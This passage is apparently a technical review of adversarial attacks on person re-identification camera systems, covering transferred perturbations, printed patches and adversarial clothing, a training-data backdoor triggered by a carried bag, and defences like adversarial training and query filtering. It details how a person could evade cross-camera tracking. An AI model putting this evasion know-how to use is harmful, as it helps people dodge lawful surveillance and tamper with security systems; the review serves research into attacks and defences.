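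MetaAttack, which trains on several datasets by meta-learning, shows why the tests have to stay separate. Against a plain ResNet50 on three unseen datasets, it reached an mDR of 93.5%, ahead of AP-Attack's 89.9%. In the table, where the target's architecture is also new, it is by far the weakest. (Its original version also changes colours, which the comparison leaves out.)

An attacker also can't tell from a high mDR whether the first page of results is free of true matches. Neither the MTGA nor the AP-Attack comparison includes rank-10 accuracy. With an average mAP of 0.212, a true match could still easily appear in the first ten results.

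### Transformers and CLIP-based targets

The average also hides large differences between targets. The next table gives mAP for networks trained on Market-1501.

| Target | Clean | MTGA | AP-Attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HACNN (convolutional) | 0.752 | 0.115 | 0.103 |
| MGN (convolutional, part-based) | 0.821 | 0.240 | 0.223 |
| TransReID (vision transformer) | 0.866 | 0.379 | 0.380 |
| PAT (vision transformer) | 0.784 | 0.405 | 0.354 |
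| PASS (vision transformer, pretrained without labels) | 0.922 | 0.159 | 0.121 |
| CLIP-ReID | 0.896 | 0.468 | 0.327 |

AP-Attack removes 86% of HACNN's mAP but only about 55% of the mAP of two vision transformers, TransReID and PAT, even though both generators had a transformer available during training. Not all vision transformers resist transferred attacks this well. PASS, which is also a transformer and has the best clean score in the table, loses 87%.

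CLIP-ReID held up best against MTGA, which lowered its rank-1 accuracy (the share of searches in which the first result is correct) from 95.5% to 53.7%. AP-Attack lowered it to 40.8%, but this was not a test on an unseen model, because AP-Attack's generator was trained with another copy of CLIP-ReID that differed only in the dataset used to adapt it. The MTGA figure is therefore the better guide for a CLIP-based target whose architecture the attacker doesn't know.

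*Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Residual Perturbation Attack* (2025) tested another transfer attack on person queries, against backbones including DenseNet-121 and ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design. It reports that the attack reduced rank-1 accuracy and mAP more than competing methods did. The attack relies on the identity labels that a network predicts for the query. In gradient experiments by Bai and colleagues, attacks based on such labels were weaker than those based on feature distance.

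### Searching between colour and infrared images

Many surveillance cameras switch to infrared at night. A system that matches daytime colour images with night-time infrared ones can't rely on the colour of a jacket, so a perturbation that mainly disrupts colour should be less effective against it.

*Modality Unified Attack for Omni-Modality Person Re-Identification* tests attacks designed for colour images on four visible-infrared systems, using colour queries and an infrared gallery. The attacks, which were trained on other networks and datasets, lowered the systems' average mAP only from 0.601 to between 0.506 and 0.541.

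To improve on this, Bian and colleagues start from a surrogate with separate branches for colour, near-infrared and thermal images. They feed colour images into the near-infrared branch and infrared images into the colour branch. Features that survive this mismatch should be those both kinds of image share, such as shape and texture, and the generator learns to change them. With a budget of 8 levels, this step raised the mDR for colour queries from 10.4% to 24.1%.

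The complete attack reached 24.4% for colour queries and 49.0% for infrared queries. The better of two older attacks made specifically for visible-infrared search reached 30.1% and 52.8%. But the newer attack doesn't require the attacker to know which kind of system he faces. Against the eight colour-only networks from the MTGA tests, it reached 55.9%, below both MTGA and AP-Attack.

Its highest figure, 62.7%, is for systems that combine colour, near-infrared and thermal images of the same person in one query. The attacker alters all three images, and both target models were trained on the surrogate's dataset, so only their architecture was unseen. Even in the more demanding colour-to-infrared test, the best attack left mAP at 70% of its clean value.

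## Printed patches in front of real cameras

Since the man at the station can't edit the cameras' images, he would have to wear the pattern and let the cameras record it.

### From the image file to the jacket

By the time a printed pattern reaches the network, it has changed in several ways:

- **Colour:** printers can't reproduce very bright or saturated colours, and lighting and camera settings alter the rest.
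- **Shape:** cloth folds and bodies turn. A flat print turned 45 degrees away from the camera appears at 71% of its width.
- **Detail:** the system scales every crop to the same size, so a distant patch still covers about the same share of the crop. But at twice the distance, the camera records it with a quarter as many pixels.
- **Position:** if the detector's box is off by a tenth of its height, the patch shifts by about 26 pixels in a crop 256 pixels tall.

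*Adversarial Camouflage* (2020) explains that strong physical attacks need large perturbations adapted to varied lighting, rotation and perspective. This rules out faint whole-image changes like UAA-GAN's.

AP-GAN computes each patch from the query image that will carry it, but a printed patch has to exist before the camera takes that image. The attacker could run the generator on an earlier photograph of himself in the same jacket, though no AP-GAN experiment tests whether a patch made for one image works on another.

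The gallery is a more serious obstacle. In AP-GAN's experiments, only the query carries a patch, but a worn sticker appears in the gallery images too. Suppose the sticker moves the wearer's feature vector by the same amount v in every image. For a query x and a true match g, the difference between the vectors is then

(f(x) + v) − (f(g) + v) = f(x) − f(g).

The true match is exactly as close as before, however large v is. The sticker can even make him easier to find if it moves the feature vectors of both images away from those of everyone who isn't wearing one. To hide him, it has to move his feature vector differently in different cameras.

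### Moving and scaling AP-GAN's patch

Zhao and colleagues simulated some of the geometric changes by transforming the finished patch before pasting it onto the query. They attacked ResNet50, and the table shows how much of its search performance recovered.

| Patch | Market-1501, mAP | Market-1501, rank-10 | DukeMTMC-reID, mAP | DukeMTMC-reID, rank-10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.722 | 97.1% | 0.650 | 93.4% |
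| Unchanged | 0.117 | 35.1% | 0.195 | 50.1% |
| Moved | 0.505 | 85.3% | 0.339 | 64.6% |
| Scaled | 0.279 | 53.2% | 0.615 | 92.5% |
| Flipped | 0.299 | 64.1% | 0.202 | 51.4% |
| Rotated | 0.287 | 62.8% | 0.259 | 59.7% |

When the patch was moved, an operator searching Market-1501 would find the right person on the first page in 85% of searches. On DukeMTMC-reID, scaling removed almost all of the adversarial pattern's effect. The mAP was 0.615, about the same as for a disc trained without the attack loss (0.621).

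The DukeMTMC-reID result for scaling may contain an error. Its rank-5 accuracy is 92.5%, equal to its rank-10 accuracy and higher than the 90.7% without any patch. Scaling also weakened the attack far less on Market-1501. Zhao and colleagues don't give the range of sizes or shifts, so the cause is hard to identify.

They acknowledge that moving and scaling "greatly weakened" the attack, yet their conclusion calls the patches robust to affine transformations, which include moving, scaling, flipping and rotating. The patch did best on DukeMTMC-reID when flipped, but a camera doesn't normally mirror a sticker. Rotations of up to 180 degrees are also rare for a pedestrian, while shifts and changes of size happen all the time.

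In other respects, the test was easier than a real-world one. Nothing was printed, so the colours were exact. The gallery images carried no patch, and each query had only one kind of transformation.

One remedy is to vary the patch during training. Claudel, Guo and Xing (2026), in *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations*, trained a patch generator with random positions, warps and blur. Bedfordshire Police supported the work. Although the title mentions only facial re-identification, the evasion tests include person re-identification. On Market-1501, the patch lowered the mAP of OSNet, the network it was trained against, from 0.90 to 0.004, while a random patch lowered it only to 0.75. Covering part of the person therefore explains little of the drop, which AP-GAN could not show because it lacks a random-patch control.

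The attack was weaker in two other cases. When the patch was a third of the size, mAP rose from 0.003 to 0.60. Claudel and colleagues also made a natural-looking version with a diffusion model, an image generator that removes noise step by step. Against a ResNet50 that the generator hadn't trained on, this version left mAP at 0.43, and the first result was still correct in 87% of searches. All their tests used image files, and they leave physical deployment to future work.

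### advPattern: one print, different feature vectors

In *advPattern*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2019) describe what they believe is the first physical attack on person re-identification. (A different group wrote Deep Mis-Ranking.) The attack optimises a pattern for one wearer by gradient descent and doesn't use a GAN.

Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker has the target network's weights but can't alter the query or the gallery, and doesn't know which images an operator will use. They also assume that he knows where the cameras are and can photograph himself from those positions beforehand, at various distances and angles.

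The method addresses the problem of the sticker appearing in every image. Each camera has its own colours, lighting and viewing angle, so the same print looks slightly different from one camera to the next. A good re-identification network is mostly insensitive to such differences, but the method optimises the pattern to amplify them.

At each step, the program takes three photographs of the attacker: a and b from one camera, and c from another. It adds the pattern to all three, with the perspective adjusted to each view. If s is the network's similarity score for two images, the program minimises the average of

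s(a, c) − β s(a, b) + κ TV,

where β and κ are weights and TV is a total-variation term like AP-GAN's, which keeps the pattern smooth. Suppose β is 1 and the images score 0.8 across cameras and 0.9 within one camera. Without the smoothness term, the objective is −0.1. If the pattern lowers the cross-camera score to 0.4 and leaves the other at 0.9, the objective falls to −0.5. The pattern then gives the man one consistent appearance per camera, and a search from one camera's image doesn't find him in another's.

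Photographs from many positions make the pattern work at more than one spot. The program also adds shifted and rescaled copies, and randomly blurs images or changes their brightness. It restricts the pattern to colours that a printer can reproduce and uses a mask to give it the outline of a logo or graffiti.

### Five people at 14 positions

Wang and colleagues filmed 30 people with three cameras on campus streets. They first pasted the patterns into the images digitally. On photographs not used to compute the patterns, one target network's rank-1 accuracy was 4.2% and its rank-10 accuracy was 16.7%.

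Five of the 30 people then wore printed patterns and stood at 14 positions, about 4 to 10 metres from one of the cameras. Each search used an image from one position as the query, and the gallery included 12 images from other cameras of the same person wearing the pattern. The researchers ran 100 searches per position.

The paper's main result is a fall in rank-1 accuracy from 87.9% to 27.1%, which *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023), a survey, repeats. The two figures aren't comparable, because 87.9% is the network's accuracy on the whole campus dataset. In the printed test, the accuracy with the pattern and the reported drop add up to 100% at every position, so the network must have ranked the right person first every time without the pattern. The 14 results with the pattern average 25.7%, not 27.1%. Accuracy in the printed test therefore fell from 100% to about 26%,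 a larger drop than the main result shows.

Every rank-1 score is a multiple of 20%, as would happen if each of the five wearers was found either always or never at a given position. In that case, the 1,400 searches amount to only 70 outcomes, and the network got 18 of them right.

The attack seems to work better at close range. Rank-1 accuracy averaged 13% at the six positions within 7 metres, compared with 35% at the eight farther away. The worst position for the attacker was 8.8 metres from the camera at an angle of 38 degrees, where the network was right 80% of the time. Wang and colleagues attribute the failures to distance and angle, which make the pattern harder for the camera to pick up. Many surveillance cameras film people from more than 10 metres away, and the test did not cover those distances.

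The printed test has no rank-10 accuracy figure either. Its mAP was 0.252, compared with 0.073 in the digital test, so true matches probably stayed on the first page more often than in the digital test, where the figure was 16.7%.

The experiment had no control with an ordinary print, but this matters less than it did for AP-GAN. An ordinary logo would appear in the query and all 12 matching images, so it would more likely help the search than hinder it.

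For impersonation, the program also pulls the wearer's feature vector towards images of a chosen person. In the printed test against a second network, that person came first in 47.1% of searches on average, with rates from 0% to 80% depending on the position.

These experiments are evidence that a worn pattern can defeat cross-camera matching, but the conditions favoured the attacker, who had the network's weights and knew the cameras. Wang and colleagues did not test the pattern on an unfamiliar camera or an unknown network, or compare it with changing jackets between cameras. They dismiss changing jackets as likely to attract attention, though putting on a coat seems less conspicuous than wearing an unusual print.

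### A GAN-made pattern on real clothes

Edge-Attack, the method in *Generative Adversarial Patches for Physical Attacks on Cross-Modal Pedestrian Re-Identification*, appears to be the only GAN-based attack on re-identification that anyone has tested on real clothing. The models it targets match colour images with infrared ones, so the attack focuses on edges, such as outlines and folds, rather than colour.

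A separate network extracts edge features from photographs of the person at five levels of detail, and a generator built on a vision transformer turns these features into a pattern. The edge network also replaces the discriminator, comparing the person wearing the pattern with infrared images of the same person. Training is meant to make their edge features differ, but minimising the published formula would bring them together, so the loss probably has the wrong sign. Training doesn't use the target network. The pattern comes from earlier photographs, which solves AP-GAN's timing problem.

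In the physical test, three people wore camouflage-style clothing made from the patterns, indoors and outdoors. The gallery held 20 people, 6 filmed by the researchers and 14 from an existing dataset. The attack targeted AGW, a standard baseline network. When the three wore ordinary clothes, AGW identified them with a rank-1 accuracy of 70% to 85% and a rank-5 accuracy of 100%. When they wore the adversarial clothes, rank-1 accuracy was 0% for all three in both search directions, and rank-5 accuracy was 5% to 15%.

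In a gallery of 20 people, random guessing would put the right person in the first five about a quarter of the time. With the clothing, this happened less often, so the clothing must have pushed the true matches down the list and not merely made them unrecognisable. The generated pattern may not be the reason, because dyes that contrast strongly in colour can look alike in infrared. Any busy print might therefore give a person sharp edges in the visible image and a plain surface in the infrared one. The study doesn't report a test with an ordinary camouflage jacket, which would have checked this.

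A digital experiment partly fills this gap. Without any of the five levels of edge information, the generator's patches lowered AGW's rank-1 accuracy on the SYSU-MM01 dataset only from 47.5% to 44.6%, while the full method lowered it to 1.1%. So just adding a generated patch to the image files had little effect on accuracy. It is unknown whether this is also true of printed cloth in front of an infrared camera.

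### A bag that the network learned to recognise

An attacker who can tamper with the training data can use an ordinary object instead of a computed pattern. In *DiffPhysBA*, Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2024) studied a backdoor attack, in which the attacker plants altered images in the data before training. They used a diffusion model to add a particular bag, such as a purple one, to some of the people in the images. The trained network works normally until someone carries the real bag, and then matches that person to an identity the attacker chose.

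This avoids most of the printing problems because the trigger is an ordinary object that the network has learned to respond to. According to the abstract, the success rate exceeds 90% in both digital and physical tests. In the detailed physical results, it ranges from 69% to 94% for six networks trained on Market-1501, and only two of them exceed 90%. None of the networks trained on MSMT17 exceeds 90%.

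Even without a backdoor, networks trained on Market-1501 had a rank-10 accuracy of only 15% to 61% on the real-world images, so part of the failure to find the right person isn't due to the attack. The success rate is a better measure because it counts matches to the chosen identity.

### Hiding from the detector

Most research on adversarial clothing targets the detector, as does most research on vehicle camouflage. According to *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026), such an attack succeeds when the detector fails to locate the person. The re-identification system then has no crop to rank.

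Lowering a detector's confidence score may not be enough to prevent re-identification. *VFACamou* (2026) points out that the detector can still draw an accurate box around the person, and if the system keeps that box, the search continues as usual. The detector also has to miss the person in almost every frame. Someone who crosses a camera's view in ten seconds appears in 250 frames at 25 frames per second, so a detector that misses them in 95% of those frames still produces about 12 crops.

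A pattern designed to fool a detector has to cause the same error from every side, so designers often repeat it across the whole garment. *AdvTiles* (2026), which builds camouflage clothing from learnable tiles, is a recent example. A pattern designed to defeat re-identification has to make images of the same garment produce different feature vectors in different cameras. A shirt that works well against detectors is therefore no evidence that a similar one would defeat re-identification.

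Detector studies offer a model for better controls. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) compared its clothing on five volunteers with ordinary clothes, clothes with a random pattern, and an earlier adversarial patch. The Edge-Attack test lacks a random-pattern garment for comparison.

No one seems to have published a printed attack on vehicle re-identification. *Infrared Adversarial Car Stickers* (2024) tested aluminium stickers on real cars, but only to hide them from infrared detectors. A printed patch would keep its shape better on a car door than on a shirt, because the door doesn't fold, but it wouldn't be visible from the other side of the car. A search could compare a query that shows the patch with gallery images that don't, which is the situation AP-GAN simulated. Matching opposite sides of a car is already difficult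 without an attack, so a test would have to measure how much difficulty the patch adds.

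## Defences and what they cost

A defender can train a network whose feature vectors change less when someone alters the image, or keep the existing network and check or clean each query image before the search.

### Training on altered images

In adversarial training, engineers attack the network while it is still learning and teach it to rank the altered images correctly. The plain version that Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Debiased Dual-Invariant Defense for Adversarially Robust Person Re-Identification*, use as their baseline works like this:

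1. Draw 64 training images, four each of 16 people. The attack needs other images of the same person as guides, and a fully random batch might not contain any.
2. Alter each image with the Furthest-Negative Attack, using the rest of the batch as guides. Zhou and colleagues use eight gradient steps and a budget of 5 on the 0 to 255 scale.
3. Pass the altered images through the network and compute the usual class loss and triplet loss with the correct identities.
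4. Update the weights to lower the loss, which moves the altered images back towards their matches. Then attack the updated network with the next batch.

Adversarial training minimises E[L(f_θ(x + δ))] over the weights θ, where L is the training loss and δ is the perturbation that the attack finds for the current θ. Bouniot and colleagues call this online adversarial training because the attack finds new perturbations as the weights change.

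### The metric-preserving defence

The earliest defence against attacks on feature distance was an offline version of adversarial training. Bai and colleagues trained an ordinary network, attacked it once to make an altered copy of the whole training set, and trained a new network on both sets together. They called the new network a metric-preserving network.

In their test on Market-1501, with altered gallery images and a budget of 5, the ordinary ResNet50 had an mAP of 0.004 and the metric-preserving one 0.741. On clean images, mAP fell only from 0.775 to 0.767. (A ResNet50 trained with the triplet loss paid more, dropping from 0.679 to 0.599.)

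Bai and colleagues tested this defence, which seems to have almost no drawbacks, on images altered using the ordinary network. Bouniot and colleagues pointed out that nobody had attacked the defended network itself. A network can learn to cope with a fixed set of perturbations and still have a gradient that an attacker can use to find new ones.

Zhou and colleagues compare defences under attacks that use the defended network's own weights. The table shows their results for ResNet50 on Market-1501, with altered queries and a budget of 8.

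| Defence | mAP, clean | Rank-1, clean | mAP, Furthest-Negative | Rank-1, Furthest-Negative | Rank-1, Self Metric |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.785 | 92.0% | 0.002 | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Metric-preserving (offline) | 0.769 | 91.0% | 0.003 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Online, Bouniot and colleagues | 0.697 | 88.2% | 0.086 | 18.1% | 35.7% |
| DAS | 0.698 | 88.4% | 0.127 | 24.9% | 49.1% |
| Online, Zhou and colleagues' baseline | 0.672 | 88.0% | 0.284 | 52.3% | 68.7% |
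| Zhou and colleagues' full method | 0.685 | 88.2% | 0.320 | 55.2% | 72.6% |

The metric-preserving defence gives almost no protection here. The online versions work better, and with the best of them the first result is correct in 55% of searches under the stronger attack. That figure falls to 46% at a budget of 10.

DAS, which Wei and colleagues published in 2024, varies the attack's budget during training. Zhou and colleagues took the scores for DAS and the other older defences from the DAS paper. Their own baseline, which contains nothing new, already reaches 0.284, so most of the rise from 0.127 to 0.320 that they credit to their method comes from differences in how the two groups trained their networks. Batch size alone matters a lot. With 32 images per batch, the baseline's rank-1 accuracy under attack was 55.9%, slightly above the full method's 55.2% with 64. Zhou and colleagues also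 report the best of three runs, so small differences may be due to chance.

### What the full method adds

A re-identification search discards the classifier used in training, so any robustness in the classifier is lost. To check this, Zhou and colleagues adversarially trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, froze everything except its classifier, and retrained the classifier on clean images. Accuracy under attack fell from 54.0% to 50.8%, so the feature extractor held most of the robustness but not all of it.

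Their method has four additions:

- A diffusion model makes extra training images of people who appear rarely or mostly in front of one camera.
- The attack's strength varies. The program multiplies each perturbation by 1.5(1 − ω), where ω is a random number between 0.3 and 0.8. A change of 5 levels becomes anything from 1.5 to 5.25. The training label also shifts very slightly towards the person that the attack aimed at.
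- A discriminator tries to tell the feature vectors of clean images from those of altered ones, and the network learns to make them indistinguishable. This is the GAN principle turned to defence, with feature vectors in place of images.
- Meta-learning splits each batch in two and favours updates on one part that also help on the other.

Added alone, these raised mAP under the Furthest-Negative Attack from 0.284 to between 0.295 and 0.310. Varying the attack's strength helped most.

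### The price on clean images

Adversarial training makes re-identification less accurate even on searches that nobody attacks, which are the vast majority. On Market-1501, the full method lowered ResNet50's mAP by 10 points. The loss was much greater on MSMT17, a harder dataset, where clean mAP fell from 0.481 to 0.234 and rank-1 accuracy, the share of searches that return the right person first, fell from 76.6% to 49.8%. Under the Furthest-Negative Attack, the defended network's rank-1 accuracy was 27%.

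Clean accuracy probably drops because the network learns to ignore faint details that an attacker can manipulate, and some of those details distinguish one person from another. A larger network, ResNet101, still lost 16 points of clean mAP on Market-1501, and its mAP under attack was 0.321, the same as ResNet50's.

The protection also weakens on new cameras. When the full method was trained on DukeMTMC-reID and tested on Market-1501, its clean rank-1 accuracy was 50.1%, close to the undefended network's 53.5%. Under attack, its accuracy fell to 21.9%, still far above the undefended network's 0.4%. A station that ran a defended public model without further training would still get the wrong top match in most searches if an attacker had the weights.

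Adversarial training takes longer than normal training because each batch needs its own attack. On one graphics card, an epoch on Market-1501 took 21 seconds with normal training, 329 with plain adversarial training and 546 with Zhou and colleagues' full method. Over 120 epochs, this comes to about 40 minutes, 11 hours and 18 hours. Zhou and colleagues call the extra time over plain adversarial training insignificant, although it is 66%. Search is no slower because the network is the same size.

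### Defended networks against generators

Zhou and colleagues tested only gradient attacks. *Prompt-driven Transferable Adversarial Attack on Person Re-Identification with Attribute-aware Textual Inversion*, which introduced AP-Attack, includes generators in a smaller experiment. The experiment covers an adversarially trained ResNet and two defences that change only the input. These are randomisation, which typically resizes and pads the image by random amounts, and JPEG compression, which discards fine detail. The table gives mAP with a budget of 8. Judging by the clean scores, the dataset was Market-1501.

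| Attack | Adversarially trained | Randomisation | JPEG, 60% quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.696 | 0.846 | 0.838 |
| MetaAttack | 0.671 | 0.678 | 0.579 |
| MUAP | 0.536 | 0.485 | 0.574 |
| Deep Mis-Ranking | 0.561 | 0.433 | 0.512 |
| AP-Attack | 0.390 | 0.266 | 0.278 |

MetaAttack and MUAP use universal perturbations, while Deep Mis-Ranking and AP-Attack use generators. Adversarial training loses the smallest share of its clean score under each of the four attacks. But its clean score is lower than JPEG compression's, so JPEG compression still scores higher under MUAP.

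AP-Attack still removes 44% of the defended network's mAP. Transferred gradient attacks did far less harm to the networks that Zhou and colleagues trained. Under the same perturbation budget, attacks made on six ordinary surrogates left mAP on Market-1501 above 0.62, compared with 0.685 on clean queries. The comparison is rough because the networks differ, but a defence that stops transferred gradient attacks may do much less against a generator trained to make transferable perturbations.

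The generators in the table were trained against an ordinary surrogate. An attacker who obtained the defended network could train against it instead. The closest available evidence on this comes from image classification, where Wang and colleagues used Deep Mis-Ranking against an adversarially trained ResNet32 on CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell from 90.6% to 47.3% with a perturbation budget (ε) of 8, and to 50.3% with a budget of 2. That difference is oddly small for a fourfold change in budget, so the experiment is weak evidence of how robustness depends on ε.

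Yang, Weng and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Robust Person Re-identification by Defending Against Universal Attackers*, train models against universal perturbations. Their attack, MetaAttack in its original form, adds one fixed pattern to every image and shifts each colour slightly, in the same way wherever it appears, to imitate the difference between two cameras. Their defence, MetaDefense, uses meta-learning with real images in one step and computer-generated people in the other. They report higher accuracy than with ordinary adversarial training, and robustness to attacks that they hadn't used in training. Robustness to a fixed pattern is an easier goal than robustness to a generator, which makes a new perturbation for each query.

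Other groups try to reduce the loss of accuracy on clean images or widen the range of attacks they defend against. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *RobusTReID*, adapt adversarial training to vision transformers, aiming to avoid an obvious drop in accuracy on clean images. *Person Re-identification Method Based on Color Attack and Joint Defence* (2021) proposes a defence based on features that stay the same when colours change.

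These experiments all use images of people and perturbations that can cover the whole image. Changing the attack in step 2 and the training set could extend adversarial training to patches or images of vehicles, but the scores above don't show how much protection that would give.

### Filtering the query

Filtering images takes much less computation than retraining the model. Bit squeezing rounds pixel values to fewer levels, and median smoothing replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood. Both depend on the filter damaging the perturbation more than the details needed for re-identification.

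In the comparison by Zhou and colleagues, under the same conditions as in the first table, the two filters together left clean mAP at 0.772 and raised mAP under the Furthest-Negative Attack only from 0.002 to 0.013. Rounding can even enlarge the attacker's change. With eight levels, the permitted values are about 36 apart, so if the attacker raises a pixel from 14 to 22, its rounded value rises from 0 to 36.

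JPEG compression and randomisation did better in the AP-Attack experiment, but that experiment used transferred attacks. Bouniot and colleagues note that defences which obscure the gradient remain vulnerable to attacks designed against them. An attacker who knows about random resizing can average the gradient over many random sizes, and one who knows about JPEG compression can include an approximation of it when training the generator.

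The defender can also change the distance measure. Bai and colleagues designed their attack against Euclidean distance and then searched with XQDA, a learned distance that weights combinations of features differently. The attack did less damage than when the search also used Euclidean distance, but switching to XQDA lowered mAP on clean images from 0.775 to 0.759. This defence relies on the attacker not knowing which distance the system uses, since the attack works with any differentiable one.

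### Detecting an altered query

A detector accepts or rejects a query without changing it. One method compares the query's feature vectors before and after filtering. If filtering moved an ordinary query's feature vector by 0.1 and an altered one's by 0.6, a threshold of 0.3 would separate them. An attacker who knows the filter can add a term to the generator's loss that keeps this distance small, though this makes the attack somewhat less effective.

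False alarms are a practical problem for detectors, because altered queries are presumably rare. If one query in 10,000 is altered and a detector flags 1% of unaltered queries, it raises about 100 false alarms for each altered query.

An operator may also notice that the results don't match the query. Bai and colleagues' targeted attack, for example, made the system return men for an image of a woman. A separate network could automate this check by comparing clothing in the query and the results. This works only if that network reads the altered query correctly, but AP-Attack trains its generator to change the clothing attributes that CLIP extracts.

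### Removing a patch or cleaning the whole image

To remove a patch, a program looks for a region with unusual texture, then covers it or fills it in from its surroundings. This assumes that the patch stands out and that the rest of the image is enough to identify the person.

In AP-GAN's experiments, a patch trained without the attack loss took only 13% off ResNet50's mAP on Market-1501, so removing an adversarial patch perfectly might restore most of the accuracy. But AP-GAN's total-variation loss smooths the patch and its edges, which makes it harder to locate. On real clothes, a program that removes every bold print would also delete the logos that help to tell people apart. A person detector can still work without those regions because it only has to recognise a human shape.

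Purification treats the whole image. A diffusion model can add enough random noise to mask the perturbation, then remove the noise step by step. The defence assumes that the model restores the person's appearance but not the perturbation, which is hard in a small, blurred crop where a badge may be hardly more distinct than the perturbation. If the model replaces the badge with plain fabric, the result looks clean but matches the wrong people. The attacker can also optimise through the purification steps, though this takes far more computation than attacking the re-identification network alone.

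### Using other images

If the operator has several images of the man, she can average their feature vectors. If one of five images is altered and its vector moves by 1.2, the average moves by only 0.24. She can also search with each image separately, in which case one unaltered image is enough to find him.

Both methods assume that the attacker has altered only some of the images. Someone with access to the files could alter all of them, and a printed pattern appears in every image of its wearer. The pattern in *advPattern* gives its wearer a consistent appearance within each camera, so averaging images from one camera wouldn't help. Using queries from two cameras would help, but the operator would first have to match the wearer across them.

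Combining two versions of the same image is an even weaker defence. PCB combines the features of a query with those of its mirror image, and Wang and colleagues found that this did not stop the Deep Mis-Ranking attack.

A nearest-neighbour defence replaces the query with the most similar images from a large database of clean pictures. This makes sense for a classifier, because if an altered photograph of a dog still has mostly dogs as its neighbours, their labels give the right answer. In re-identification, the neighbours would have to show the same person, and a database of strangers has no such images. If the database does contain that person, the defence has to perform the same search that the attack disrupts. It can work only if it finds the neighbours with a different network to which the attack doesn't transfer, and the operator could then use that network for the original search.

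### Do part-based networks resist better?

MGN kept more accuracy than ResNet50 under both UAA-GAN and AP-GAN, and PCB did slightly better than ResNet50 under Deep Mis-Ranking, but all three models lost most of their accuracy. Results from transferred attacks show that this advantage depends on the attack. The AP-Attack paper tests MGN and BOT, a strong ResNet50 baseline with global features, against the same generators. All attacks in the table were trained on DukeMTMC-reID with a ResNet-based surrogate. The perturbation budget is 8, and the scores are mAP.

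| Attack | BOT, Market-1501 | MGN, Market-1501 | BOT, DukeMTMC-reID | MGN, DukeMTMC-reID |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.854 | 0.821 | 0.762 | 0.662 |
| GAP | 0.461 | 0.606 | 0.129 | 0.164 |
| PDCL-Attack | 0.287 | 0.497 | 0.118 | 0.126 |
| Deep Mis-Ranking | 0.463 | 0.467 | 0.144 | 0.084 |
| AP-Attack | 0.220 | 0.223 | 0.061 | 0.037 |

MGN does better than BOT under GAP and PDCL-Attack, but under the other two attacks it is level with BOT on Market-1501 and worse on DukeMTMC-reID. BOT resembles the surrogate more closely, so MGN's advantage under GAP and PDCL-Attack may come mainly from being less like the surrogate.

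Bai and colleagues transferred perturbations from a ResNet50 to other networks on Market-1501, with a budget of 5. HACNN, which uses attention, kept an mAP of 0.380, while the best plain network kept 0.255. But HACNN did worse than ResNet50 when Wang and colleagues trained a generator against HACNN itself. They suggest that attention may make a network easier to attack. Training with extra GAN-generated images didn't protect a network either.

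Architecture matters more after adversarial training. Zhou and colleagues repeated their tests with APNet, another network that uses attention. Under the Furthest-Negative Attack on Market-1501, with a budget of 8, mAP without any defence was 0.007 for APNet and 0.002 for ResNet50. With the full defence, it was 0.374 for APNet and 0.320 for ResNet50. The defended APNet also had a higher clean mAP than the defended ResNet50, at 0.733 compared with 0.685.
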